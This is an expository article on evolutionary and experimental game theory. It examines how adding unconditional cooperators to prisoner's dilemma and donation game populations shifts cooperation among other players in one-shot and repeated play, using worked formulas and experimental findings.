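# Adding unconditional cooperators to a population: how the chance of meeting one changes cooperation among everyone else

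## What changes when unconditional cooperators are added?

In game theory, an unconditional cooperator always cooperates, whatever the partner does. Most players adjust to what pays, to what others do, or to what they expect others to do. Researchers add unconditional cooperators to models, computer simulations and laboratory groups to see whether these ordinary players then cooperate more. Masuda (2012) called the added players zealots in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*. Si, He and colleagues (2024) called them cooperative bots in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, and Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) called them Samaritans in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*.

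The findings conflict. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in existing models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilize cooperation. In *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*, Zhang found that stubborn cooperators hold cooperation back in a spatial model. In the experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), average contributions to a group fund were nearly the same whether the bot in the group always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or contributed nothing. Differences in the game, the kinds of player who face the cooperators, and whose cooperation is counted explain some of this conflict, but not all of it.

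### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about two prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

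T > R > P > S.

The table below shows one player's payoffs in a version that Baader, Gächter and colleagues gave to participants online (*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, 2022).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 500 (R) | 180 (S) |
| Player defects | 600 (T) | 400 (P) |

Defecting earns a player 600 instead of 500 if the partner cooperates, and 400 instead of 180 if the partner defects. A player who wants only the larger payoff will therefore defect, whatever they expect the partner to do. If both players reason this way, each gets 400, although each would have gotten 500 if both had cooperated.

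*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) calls the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, the greed or temptation term, and the gain from defecting against a defector, P − S, the fear or risk term. Here greed is 100 and fear is 220. In another version from the same experiment, greed is 300 and fear is 110. The gap between the two terms matters because unconditional cooperators change the mix of partners a player meets.

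Many models use a simpler special case, the donation game. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b; to defect is to do nothing. In the earlier notation T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Now defecting saves exactly 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, so greed and fear are equal. This makes the mathematics easy and rules out any effect that depends on a difference between them.

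### Kinds of player

A self-interested player cares only about his or her own payoff and so defects in a single encounter. Real people often do not. Cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is common both in the laboratory and outside it, and one explanation is that people put some weight on what the partner gets. Hashidate writes this as

own payoff + α × partner's payoff,

where α measures altruism. Take a player with α = 0.5 in the first table. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 500 + 250 = 750 to this player, and defecting is worth 600 + 90 = 690. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 180 + 300 = 480 and defecting 400 + 200 = 600. The player wants to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even if the two will never meet again. Such a person is a conditional cooperator: someone who prefers to cooperate if enough others are expected to.

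The same formula suggests that a natural unconditional cooperator would be unusual. With these payoffs, a player who knows that the partner will defect still prefers to cooperate only if α is above 1.1, which means the player cares more about a stranger's earnings than their own. Consistent with this, in the one-shot game in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, participants cooperated while expecting the partner to defect in only 1.5% of decisions by the less altruistic and 2.8% of decisions by the more altruistic. A researcher who wants to study a population with 10% or 30% unconditional cooperators therefore usually has to add them, as programmed players or as fixed agents in a model.

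Conditional cooperators are much more common than unconditional ones. Baader and colleagues asked participants how they would respond to a partner who had already cooperated and to one who had already defected. Across eight sets of payoffs, 27% to 48% chose to cooperate only with a cooperator, and 40% to 59% chose to defect either way. More than 70% changed their answer at least once as the payoffs changed, so a person who is a conditional cooperator in one game may be a free rider in the next. A result about how conditional cooperators react to unconditional ones may therefore not hold under different payoffs.

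When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player can also be a reciprocator, who cooperates first and answers defection with defection. In tit-for-tat, the best-known example, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. In grim trigger, a player who has met one defection defects forever after. Reciprocators and conditional cooperators can behave alike, but their reasons may differ. A purely self-interested player may reciprocate because defecting now would mean losing future cooperation, whereas a conditional cooperator gives up money even when there are no future rounds. The opposite of an unconditional cooperator is an unconditional defector, who defects in every encounter.

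García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, call the strategy of always cooperating AllC. Players in their models can adopt AllC and later drop it, whereas an added unconditional cooperator never drops it. The counts below therefore treat a player who cooperates every time but is free to stop as an ordinary player.

Several papers use players who are only nearly unconditional. In two of the three set-ups Si and colleagues simulated, the bots cooperate with probability 0.9 by default. Masuda also studied imperfect zealots, who sometimes update their behaviour as ordinary players do. The honest players in Li and Lukyanov's *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) are further from unconditional, because they cooperate with partners whose record is clean and defect against those with a recorded defection. This gives ordinary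 players a reason to keep their records clean, which a truly unconditional cooperator does not.

### The cooperator share and the cooperation rate

Two quantities describe the effect of adding unconditional cooperators. The cooperator share, z, is the fraction of encounters that are with an unconditional cooperator. The outcome, x, is the cooperation rate among ordinary players.

In a large well-mixed population, where every player is equally likely to meet every other, the chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator, z, equals their share of the population. In a small population, z is slightly higher for ordinary players because they can't be their own partners. With nine ordinary players and one unconditional cooperator, the cooperator makes up a tenth of the population but a ninth of each ordinary player's possible partners. On a network, the chance varies from player to player. If unconditional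 cooperators occupy a random 10% of the places on a grid, and everyone plays only with their eight nearest neighbours, about 43% of players have no unconditional cooperator next to them.

Total cooperation, counting everyone, is

z + (1 − z)x.

The total cooperation rate can be misleading because it can rise even when ordinary players cooperate less. Suppose 20 of 100 players cooperate. If unconditional cooperators replace 30 of the players, and only 7 of the 70 remaining ordinary players then cooperate, total cooperation rises from 20% to 37%, but cooperation among ordinary players falls from 20% to 10%. Even if all 70 defected, the total would still be 30%. Whenever z, the share of unconditional cooperators, is larger than the original cooperation rate, the total rises no matter what the ordinary players do, so the rise isn't evidence that they responded to the newcomers.

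If a paper reports only the total cooperation rate, C, and the share of unconditional cooperators, z, the rate among ordinary players is (C − z)/(1 − z). In the example, that is 0.07/0.7, or 10%. This conversion is often unnecessary because the reported rate already excludes the unconditional cooperators, as it does in Si and colleagues' study of bots and in Cardillo and Masuda's *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019). Li and Lukyanov exclude only some of the fixed players. Their model has young and old players, and their main measure omits the honest old ones but includes the honest young ones, so a different variable is needed to find how ordinary players behave.

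The total has one use for an ordinary player deciding how to act. In a large well-mixed population, it is also the chance that the player's next partner will cooperate.

### Replacing players and adding players

There are two ways to bring unconditional cooperators into a population. One is to replace ordinary players and keep the size constant, as in the example of 100. The other is to keep all the ordinary players and add newcomers. Masuda sets the quantity of ordinary players to 1 and adds a quantity y of zealots. The population then has size 1 + y, and the cooperator share is

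z = y/(1 + y).

When y, the number of unconditional cooperators per ordinary player, is small, it is close to z, their share of the population. For example, y = 0.1 gives a share of about 9%. The gap widens as y grows, with y = 0.5 giving 33% and y = 1 giving 50%. Reaching z = 0.3 takes about 0.43 unconditional cooperators for each ordinary player.

Readers can easily confuse these conventions because a single paper may use both. Cardillo and Masuda replace players with unconditional cooperators in their simulations but add cooperators in their equations for infinite populations, and they use the same symbol for both. A value of 0.4 therefore means 40% of the population in the simulations but 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, in the equations. Booker and colleagues similarly use N for the number of humans in their well-mixed model and for the number of all players in their network simulations.

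The two methods are equivalent in a large well-mixed population once both are expressed in terms of z, but they can differ elsewhere. On a network, replacing a player removes someone the neighbours may have relied on. In a small group, replacement can change x even when nobody changes their behaviour. If two of ten players cooperate and a researcher replaces three of the defectors, two of the remaining seven original players cooperate, which raises the rate from 20% to 29%. Choosing the replaced players at random removes this bias on average, though not in every group.

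### How ordinary players respond

What the ordinary players do next depends on how they make up their minds, and the literature contains three quite different accounts of that.

Some models assume that players choose the best reply, meaning that each player estimates the probability q that the partner will cooperate and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. Cooperating yields qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting yields qT + (1 − q)P. Unconditional cooperators affect this choice by changing q and, in repeated games, by continuing to cooperate after a defection.

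In imitation models, players copy each other's behaviour rather than calculate what to do. A player observes someone else and is more likely to copy them if they have earned more. The selection strength determines how much payoff differences affect this probability. Adding unconditional cooperators has two effects. Defectors who meet them earn more, which makes defection more likely to be copied. But players can also copy the unconditional cooperators, who keep cooperating however low their payoffs are.

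Players may also learn from their own payoffs, as many reinforcement-learning programs do. Such a learner tries both actions and shifts towards the one that has given it higher payoffs. It does not need to know anyone else's payoffs or understand the game. An unconditional cooperator can affect the learner only through their encounters, including those in which the learner tries defecting.

García and Traulsen expect mechanisms that align individual and group incentives through payoffs to work regardless of how agents learn. This probably does not apply to unconditional cooperators, because adding them does not change the payoff table. It changes only who meets whom and whose behaviour others see, so there is good reason to expect best repliers, imitators and learners to react differently to the same z.

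### Thresholds and reversals

The results can be plotted with z on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis. When there is a threshold, the curve stays low as z grows, then jumps to a high level at a value of z called the critical mass. In a reversal, the curve slopes downward over some range of z, so each additional unconditional cooperator lowers cooperation among the ordinary players. The curve can fall over this range and still stay above its level at z = 0. In that case, ordinary players cooperate more when there are a few unconditional cooperators than when there are many, but they cooperate least when there are none.

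A downward slope means that adding unconditional cooperators reduces cooperation only if the population would settle on that part of the curve. Li and Lukyanov give an example where it would not. Their players act once when young and once when old, and a young player who defects against a cooperator carries a mark that the next partner sees. When the temptation payoff is three times the reward and between a half and two thirds of the players are honest, the model has three equilibria: none of the other young players cooperate with partners who have a clean record, all of them do, or some fraction does. The last equilibrium is unstable. If players expect slightly more cooperation than this fraction, their best replies lead to full cooperation, and if they expect slightly less, to none. The fraction is therefore the level of cooperation players must expect before cooperation can spread. By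 the formula in the paper, it falls from about 45% to about 24% as the honest share rises from 55% to 60%, so extra honest players make high cooperation easier to reach.

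## Can they change what is worth doing in a single encounter?

An ordinary player who meets a stranger for one round of the prisoner's dilemma does not know which kind of player the stranger is. In a large well-mixed population, the chance that the stranger cooperates is the total cooperation rate,

p = z + (1 − z)x.

The gain from defecting is the average payoff from defecting minus the average payoff from cooperating:

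gain = p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

The gain from defecting is an average of greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, weighted by how likely the partner is to cooperate. Both terms are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so the gain is positive however likely cooperation is. A perfectly self-interested player therefore defects whether none of the strangers are unconditional cooperators or nine in ten are. The partner can't respond to a defection in a later round, as they could in repeated play.

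Unconditional cooperators do change the size of the gain. As p goes from 0 to 1, a defector's earnings rise by T − P and a cooperator's by R − S. If greed exceeds fear, the defector's earnings rise more and the gain from defecting grows. If fear exceeds greed, the gain shrinks. Two sets of payoffs show the difference:

- In the high-greed game, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is 2, fear is 1, and the gain is 1 + p.
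- In the high-fear game, T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Greed is 1, fear is 2, and the gain is 2 − p.

The size of the gain from defecting matters to players who defect more reliably when more money is at stake, but not to a perfect calculator, who defects whenever the gain is positive.

### Noisy choice

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modelled players of this kind. Their players usually choose the action with the higher expected payoff but sometimes choose the other, and they expect everyone else to do the same. In the logit version, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain step by step, the probability of cooperating is

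x = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × gain)).

λ measures how closely players' choices follow their payoffs. At λ = 0 they cooperate half the time regardless of payoffs, and as λ grows they approach perfect best replies. In between, errors that lower a player's payoff more are rarer. The randomness in their choices can represent mistakes, or motives that a researcher does not observe.

The gain depends on p, and p depends on x, so the equilibrium x solves an equation with x on both sides. With λ = 1 and no unconditional cooperators, the equation for the high-greed game is x = 1/(1 + exp(1 + x)), which gives x = 0.227. When half of all encounters are with unconditional cooperators, p is about 0.585, the gain is 1.585, and x is 0.170. The table compares this with the high-fear game and with the earlier donation game (b = 3, c = 1), where greed and fear both equal 1.

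| Cooperator share (z) | x, high-greed game | x, donation game | x, high-fear game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Adding unconditional cooperators therefore lowers cooperation among ordinary players in one prisoner's dilemma, raises it in another and has no effect in a third. The direction depends on whether greed or fear is larger. The size of the effect depends on λ, which cannot be worked out from the payoffs. At λ = 5, cooperation in the high-greed game falls tenfold, from about 0.6% to 0.06%, but the absolute change is too small to notice in a laboratory.

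Noisy self-interest keeps x below one half, because the gain from defecting is always positive. The equation also has exactly one solution at each z in any prisoner's dilemma, so the curve can slope up or down but cannot jump, and a critical mass requires players with some other motive.

### The conditional cooperator's threshold

Suppose a player values mutual cooperation for its own sake, and write v for that value in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperating is then worth p(R + v) + (1 − p)S, while defecting is still worth pT + (1 − p)P. The player prefers to cooperate when

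p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R + v − T)).

This requires v to be larger than T − R. With a smaller v, the player would defect even when certain of meeting a cooperator. In the high-greed game with v = 3, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. It falls to a third if v = 4 and rises to two thirds if v = 2.5, so, other things equal, people who value mutual cooperation more need to expect less cooperation from others before they will cooperate. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) derive the same condition for any utilities a player might attach to the four outcomes.

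Unconditional cooperators can therefore change what is worth doing for these players by raising p above the threshold. Since p is at least z, a share of unconditional cooperators above 0.5 is enough to do this for a player whose threshold is 0.5, even if every other ordinary player defects.

It matters that v applies specifically to mutual cooperation, because plain altruism, in which a player adds α times the partner's payoff to their own, does not always produce a conditional cooperator. In the high-greed game, cooperating gives a defecting partner 4 more and a cooperating partner only 3 more, and the altruist gives up less by cooperating with a defector. A player with α = 0.5 therefore prefers to cooperate only while p is below two thirds, so adding unconditional cooperators can turn this player into a defector. In the high-fear game, the same player cooperates only once p is above a third.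 In general, altruism makes defection less attractive, but each rise in p changes an altruist's gain from defecting in the same direction as a self-interested player's, and by 1 + α times as much.

### From thresholds to cascades

When thresholds differ, one person's cooperation can bring in the next. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with a riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group that must already have joined before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The person with a threshold of 0% breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1%. Those two bring in the person at 2%, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1% is replaced by another at 2%, the crowd is almost the same, but the riot stops at one person.

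An unconditional cooperator is a player with threshold 0. If someone swaps the most reluctant member of the stalled crowd for a second such person, two people act from the start, the two with threshold 2 follow, and the cascade runs through everybody. In Granovetter's notation, F(r) is the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below r, and participation moves from r to F(r) at each step. Adding a share z of unconditional cooperators to a population of conditional ones changes the rule to

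next p = z + (1 − z)F(p).

The process stops where the two sides are equal. A small change in z can remove a low stopping point, so that p rises to a much higher one. Granovetter found a similar jump when he varied the spread of thresholds instead. With an average threshold of 25 out of 100, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the spread widened, then jumped to nearly 100.

His rioters can see who has joined, but players in a single simultaneous encounter can only guess whether the other will cooperate. Applying the rule to the prisoner's dilemma requires assuming that people either play a series of strangers and learn the latest cooperation rate, or reason through the steps in advance.

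Data from Charness and colleagues give some idea of real thresholds. They had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play one game once, then asked them what percentage of players had cooperated. Only 4% of those who guessed below 10% had cooperated themselves, compared with 23% of those who guessed between 40% and 50%, 60% of those who guessed between 60% and 70%, and 100% of those who guessed 90% or more. If we read these figures as F(p), the curve stays close to the line where actual cooperation equals expected cooperation, except for a dip between about 30% and 50%. By the rule above, a population would need a cooperator share of about 26% to get past the dip, after which nearly everyone would cooperate. That number is only suggestive, because it pools four games with different payoffs, the dip is based on a few dozen people, and people guessed after choosing, so their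 choices may have influenced their guesses.

Noise can partly replace unconditional cooperators. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced Granovetter's exact thresholds with a logistic curve, so that people occasionally join before their threshold is reached or fail to join after it is. A small amount of this noise made cascades less sensitive to gaps in the thresholds and let some groups start without a committed instigator. Adding a few unconditional cooperators to a population that already contains noisy players may therefore matter less than the exact-threshold model suggests.

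### A population with both kinds of player

If a population contains both noisy self-interested players and conditional cooperators, a fall and a jump can appear on the same curve. The following calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a finding about any real population. Half of the ordinary players are self-interested, with λ = 1, and half are conditional cooperators, with v = 3. Everyone plays the high-greed game, so each conditional cooperator cooperates if p is above 0.5 and otherwise defects. They expect little cooperation at the start.

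| Cooperator share (z) | Self-interested players who cooperate | Conditional cooperators who cooperate | All ordinary players (x) | Everyone (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 22% | 0% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 19% | 0% | 9% | 46% |
| 0.46 | 15% | 100% | 57% | 77% |

Up to z ≈ 0.45, only the self-interested ordinary players respond, and they defect more. At about 0.45, p reaches 0.5, all the conditional cooperators switch to cooperating, and x jumps from 9% to 57%. The range in which cooperation among ordinary players falls therefore ends at the critical mass. A researcher who tested only shares of 0%, 20% and 40% would conclude that unconditional cooperators do slight harm, and would miss the large benefit that begins at about 45%. Total cooperation rises throughout, so measuring it alone would not reveal the fall in x.

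The starting point matters as much as z. If the conditional cooperators had expected high cooperation at the outset, x would have been about 59% without any unconditional cooperators, and adding some would have lowered it only slightly. For the same reason, the unconditional cooperators need not stay. If they all left after the jump, p would drop from 77% to 57%, which is still enough to keep the conditional cooperators cooperating. But if conditional cooperators made up only 30% of ordinary players, too few people would cooperate to keep p above 50% after the unconditional cooperators left, and the population would return to low cooperation.

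In the high-fear game, v = 3 also gives a threshold of 0.5, and x also jumps at a share of 0.45. But here x rises from 6% to 9% before jumping to 61%. The fall in the table is entirely due to greed exceeding fear.

The fall and the jump also depend on the conditional cooperators having the same threshold. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x in the high-greed game rises smoothly from 23% at z = 0 to 42% at z = 0.45. Some conditional cooperators now start cooperating when the first unconditional cooperators are added, and they outnumber the self-interested players who switch to defection.

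Evidence on actual mixtures favours the smoother case, though not decisively. In *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), 84 people in groups of four divided money between themselves and a group fund, and could revise their contributions after seeing the group's current total. The study classified 63% of participants as conditional cooperators and 20% as free riders. The conditional cooperators tended to give more as others gave more, roughly matching the average, instead of switching from nothing to everything at one point. But participants could contribute any amount, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each person has to cooperate or defect, so cooperation would still jump if many people had similar thresholds.

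### Do people respond to greed and fear as the formula predicts?

Noisy self-interest predicts cooperation below 50% in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but this prediction depends on what is assumed about the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that noisy-choice equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game if the errors are unrestricted. Goeree and colleagues answer that it cannot do so under the standard assumption that the errors on the two actions are independent and follow the same distribution. Players then choose each action half the time when the payoffs are equal, and the worse action no more often than the better one.

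Cooperation rates exceed the 50% limit often enough to rule out noisy self-interest as a full explanation. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, 60% of participants cooperated when mutual cooperation paid most. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) found 75% cooperation among participants who had to make one choice for ten anonymous partners.

Players' expectations are a closer test, because unconditional cooperators affect others' choices by changing p. When greed exceeds fear, noisy self-interested players who expect more cooperation should cooperate less. Charness and colleagues used payoffs of T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, with R set to 3, 4, 5 or 6, so fear was always 1 and greed was 4, 3, 2 or 1. In the three games where greed exceeded fear, cooperators guessed that 47%, 59% and 65% of players had cooperated, while defectors guessed 28%, 35% and 30%.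 Cooperators therefore expected more cooperation than defectors did, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts and fits conditional cooperation.

Some of the link between expecting cooperation and cooperating may be projection, since people who have just cooperated may assume that others did too. Heuer and Orland asked participants what they expected before they chose, in a game where greed was 10 cents and fear 5. Among participants who could decide how many of their ten partners to cooperate with, those who expected more cooperation also cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.40. Among those who had to treat all ten alike, the correlation was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero with 48 people. Neither experiment tested whether changing people's expectations, as adding unconditional cooperators would, changes how much they cooperate.

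The evidence on the payoffs themselves is more mixed. Charness and colleagues saw cooperation rise from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60% as R increased. A higher R reduces greed, as the formula requires, but it also increases the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed eight games to separate these influences. Students and online workers played all eight without learning any results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

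| Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | R − P | Students, all games | Online workers, all games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 300 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 100 | 180 | 300 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 300 | 110 | 300 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 300 | 180 | 300 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 100 | 220 | 100 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 100 | 360 | 100 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 300 | 220 | 100 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 300 | 360 | 100 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

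Greed lowered cooperation by around 10 percentage points on average among people who played all eight games, but had no clear effect on people who saw only one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that a large temptation stands out only when people can compare it with a smaller one. Fear had no significant effect in either design, but this is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the experiment varied fear less than greed. If players expected half of the others to cooperate, the changes in fear should have had about half the effect of the changes in greed, but they had about a quarter of the effect among those who played all eight games.

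The margin between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, R − P, was the only influence that Gächter and colleagues found in both designs. It is not part of the gain from defecting. However, they held fear constant as a percentage of P, so fear is twice as large in absolute terms in the games with a small margin. Fear differs much less between two rows of the table, at 180 in one and 220 in the other. Greed is 100 in both, but R − P falls from 300 to 100. Cooperation drops from 45% to 38% among students, from 60% to 50% among online workers who played every game, and from 64% to 47% among those who played only one.

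Mengel (2018) gave fear a larger role in an earlier survey of 96 studies, *Risk and Temptation*, concluding that an index of fear best explained cooperation in one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed her 73 games played once or with randomly changing partners, keeping only the 36 that were strict prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gave the pair the highest total. The estimated effect of fear shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer significant, but with so few games the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one Mengel reported.

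The importance of R − P makes more sense if many people are conditional cooperators. Gächter and colleagues point out that as the payoff from mutual cooperation rises further above the payoff from mutual defection, mutual cooperation becomes more attractive to people who dislike unequal outcomes or care about the total payoff. In the threshold formula, that would mean a larger v and so a lower threshold. Fewer unconditional cooperators would then be needed to set off a cascade, even if greed and fear stayed the same.

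## What changes when the same players meet repeatedly?

When the same two players will probably meet again, even a self-interested player may have a reason to cooperate with a reciprocator, who would respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. An unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating, so a self-interested player loses nothing by defecting against one.

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose that after every round the pair plays again with probability d, the continuation probability. With d = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average. A self-interested player can then expect these total earnings:

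| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates throughout | 10 | 10 |
| Player defects throughout | 3 | 15 |

Cooperating with the reciprocator earns a player 7 more than defecting, while cooperating with the unconditional cooperator earns 5 less. A player who could tell them apart would cooperate with the reciprocator and defect against the unconditional cooperator. The calculations below assume that players cannot tell them apart at the start.

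### A ceiling on the cooperator share

Suppose that every ordinary player uses grim trigger. Everyone cooperates in the first round, and as long as nobody defects, nobody learns which kind of partner they have. A player who cooperates throughout earns (b − c)/(1 − d). A player who defects throughout earns b in every round against an unconditional cooperator, but b only once against a grim-trigger player. Cooperating is at least as good if

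(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ zb/(1 − d) + (1 − z)b,

which simplifies to

z ≤ 1 − c/(db).

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.8, the ceiling is 58%. The same condition can be written as db(1 − z) ≥ c, so the cost of cooperating now must not exceed the expected benefit it adds in the next round. Cooperating adds that benefit only if there is a next round and the partner would otherwise have withheld it.

Below the ceiling, ordinary players can sustain full cooperation, but they could also do so without unconditional cooperators, whose presence only weakens the threat of retaliation. Above the ceiling, defection yields a higher payoff, so full cooperation can't be sustained. A harsher strategy would not help, because grim trigger already reduces a defector's later earnings from ordinary players to zero. Universal defection among ordinary players is also an equilibrium at every z, so cooperation is possible below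 the ceiling but not guaranteed.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the ceiling is 1 − (T − R)/(d(T − P)). It does not depend on the sucker's payoff S, because a player who cooperates in this population never meets a defector. Fear therefore has no separate effect here, although it mattered in the single encounter. At d = 0.8, the ceiling is 37.5% in the earlier high-greed game and 58% in the high-fear game.

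Ordinary players could cooperate above the ceiling if they had a way to recognize one another. For example, they could all defect in the first round, then cooperate with anyone who had also defected and keep defecting against anyone who had cooperated. This is an equilibrium in the donation game whenever d is at least c/b, however large z is. Their cooperation rate would be d(1 − z), or 32% at z = 0.6. But players would somehow have to settle on treating an opening defection as a friendly signal.

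### Testing a partner with one defection

Tit-for-tat lets a self-interested player find out the partner's type with a smaller loss of payoff. The player defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. A tit-for-tat partner defects in the second round and cooperates in the third, so the player can cooperate from then on. A partner who cooperates in the second round despite the defection is an unconditional cooperator, and the player can defect for the rest of the game.

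Compared with cooperating throughout, the test has these effects when b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.8:

- Against an unconditional cooperator, the player saves 1 in the first round and 1 in every round from the third onwards. The average gain is c + d²c/(1 − d) = 1 + 3.2 = 4.2.
- Against a tit-for-tat partner, the player saves 1 in the first round but misses a benefit of 3 in the second, which takes place with probability 0.8. The average loss is db − c = 2.4 − 1 = 1.4.

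The test is worthwhile when 4.2z > 1.4(1 − z), which means z above 25%. Between 25% and 58%, therefore, grim trigger can support cooperation but tit-for-tat cannot. The test is worth the risk against tit-for-tat because the player can restore cooperation afterward, whereas a single defection against grim trigger would end it permanently.

When relationships last longer, a player who defects to test a partner loses more if the partner plays grim trigger, but has more rounds in which to exploit the partner if they cooperate unconditionally.

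| Continuation probability (d) | Average rounds | Ceiling with grim trigger | Testing tit-for-tat pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 58% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 65% | 9% |

People seem to notice how reliably a partner reciprocates. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move only with some probability. The experiment used two probabilities, chosen so that a payoff-maximizing player would respond to them differently, and the adolescents cooperated more at the higher one, as predicted. This supports the idea that diluting reciprocity weakens cooperation, although a partner who reciprocates unreliably differs from a population in which some partners never retaliate.

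The exact thresholds are less reliable. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told participants that their robot opponents used grim trigger, so there was no doubt about the partner's strategy. Participants cooperated more in the first round when the continuation probability was higher, as the theory predicts, but overall they cooperated more than it predicts. Some also defected after cooperating, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. With people, then, cooperation is more likely to decline gradually around a 58% ceiling than to collapse suddenly.

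### How many reciprocators does it take to match defectors?

The ceiling assumes that ordinary players already cooperate. Suppose instead that most of them always defect and only a share r of the whole population reciprocates. A reciprocator earns (b − c)/(1 − d) with every reciprocator and unconditional cooperator, and loses c once to every defector. A defector earns b/(1 − d) from every unconditional cooperator, b from every reciprocator and nothing from other defectors. Their average earnings are equal when

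(z + r)(b − c)/(1 − d) − (1 − z − r)c = zb/(1 − d) + rb.

Solving for r gives the critical share of reciprocators:

r = [c(1 − d) + zcd] / [d(b − c)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.8, it rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of unconditional cooperators.

| Cooperator share (z) | Critical share, whole population | Critical share, ordinary players only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
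| 0.1 | 17.5% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 54% |
| 0.58 | 42% | 100% |

The last row is the ceiling again. There, even if every ordinary player reciprocates, they earn no more than a first defector would.

This result is familiar for z = 0. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) describes how repeated play turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the tipping point between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, and how punishments and rewards move it. Extra punishment of defectors has sharply diminishing returns in his model. Unconditional cooperators move the tipping point in defectors' favor, because a defector gets 15 from playing one and a reciprocator gets only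 10.

In this calculation, programmed reciprocators would be much better than unconditional cooperators at helping cooperation get started in a hostile population. If 13% of the population always used tit-for-tat, reciprocating would already earn more than defecting. If 13% always cooperated instead, another 19% of the population would have to reciprocate for reciprocating to earn as much as defecting.

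### Drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation

Once there are no defectors left, a reciprocator never has to retaliate, so it behaves and earns exactly like a player who always cooperates. Ordinary players can then drift from reciprocity to AllC, the strategy of always cooperating, without losing anything. As Khodarinova and Webb point out in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, this means tit-for-tat is not asymptotically stable, so a population that strays slightly from it need not return. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) explain in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* that if everyone cooperates unconditionally, defectors can invade because no one retaliates.

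The ceiling applies to the total share of players who always cooperate, whether a researcher added them or they drifted into AllC. With no added cooperators and the usual values of b, c and d, 58% of the population must drift into AllC before a defector can profit. If added cooperators already make up 40% of the population, only another 18% must drift, which is less than a third of the ordinary players.

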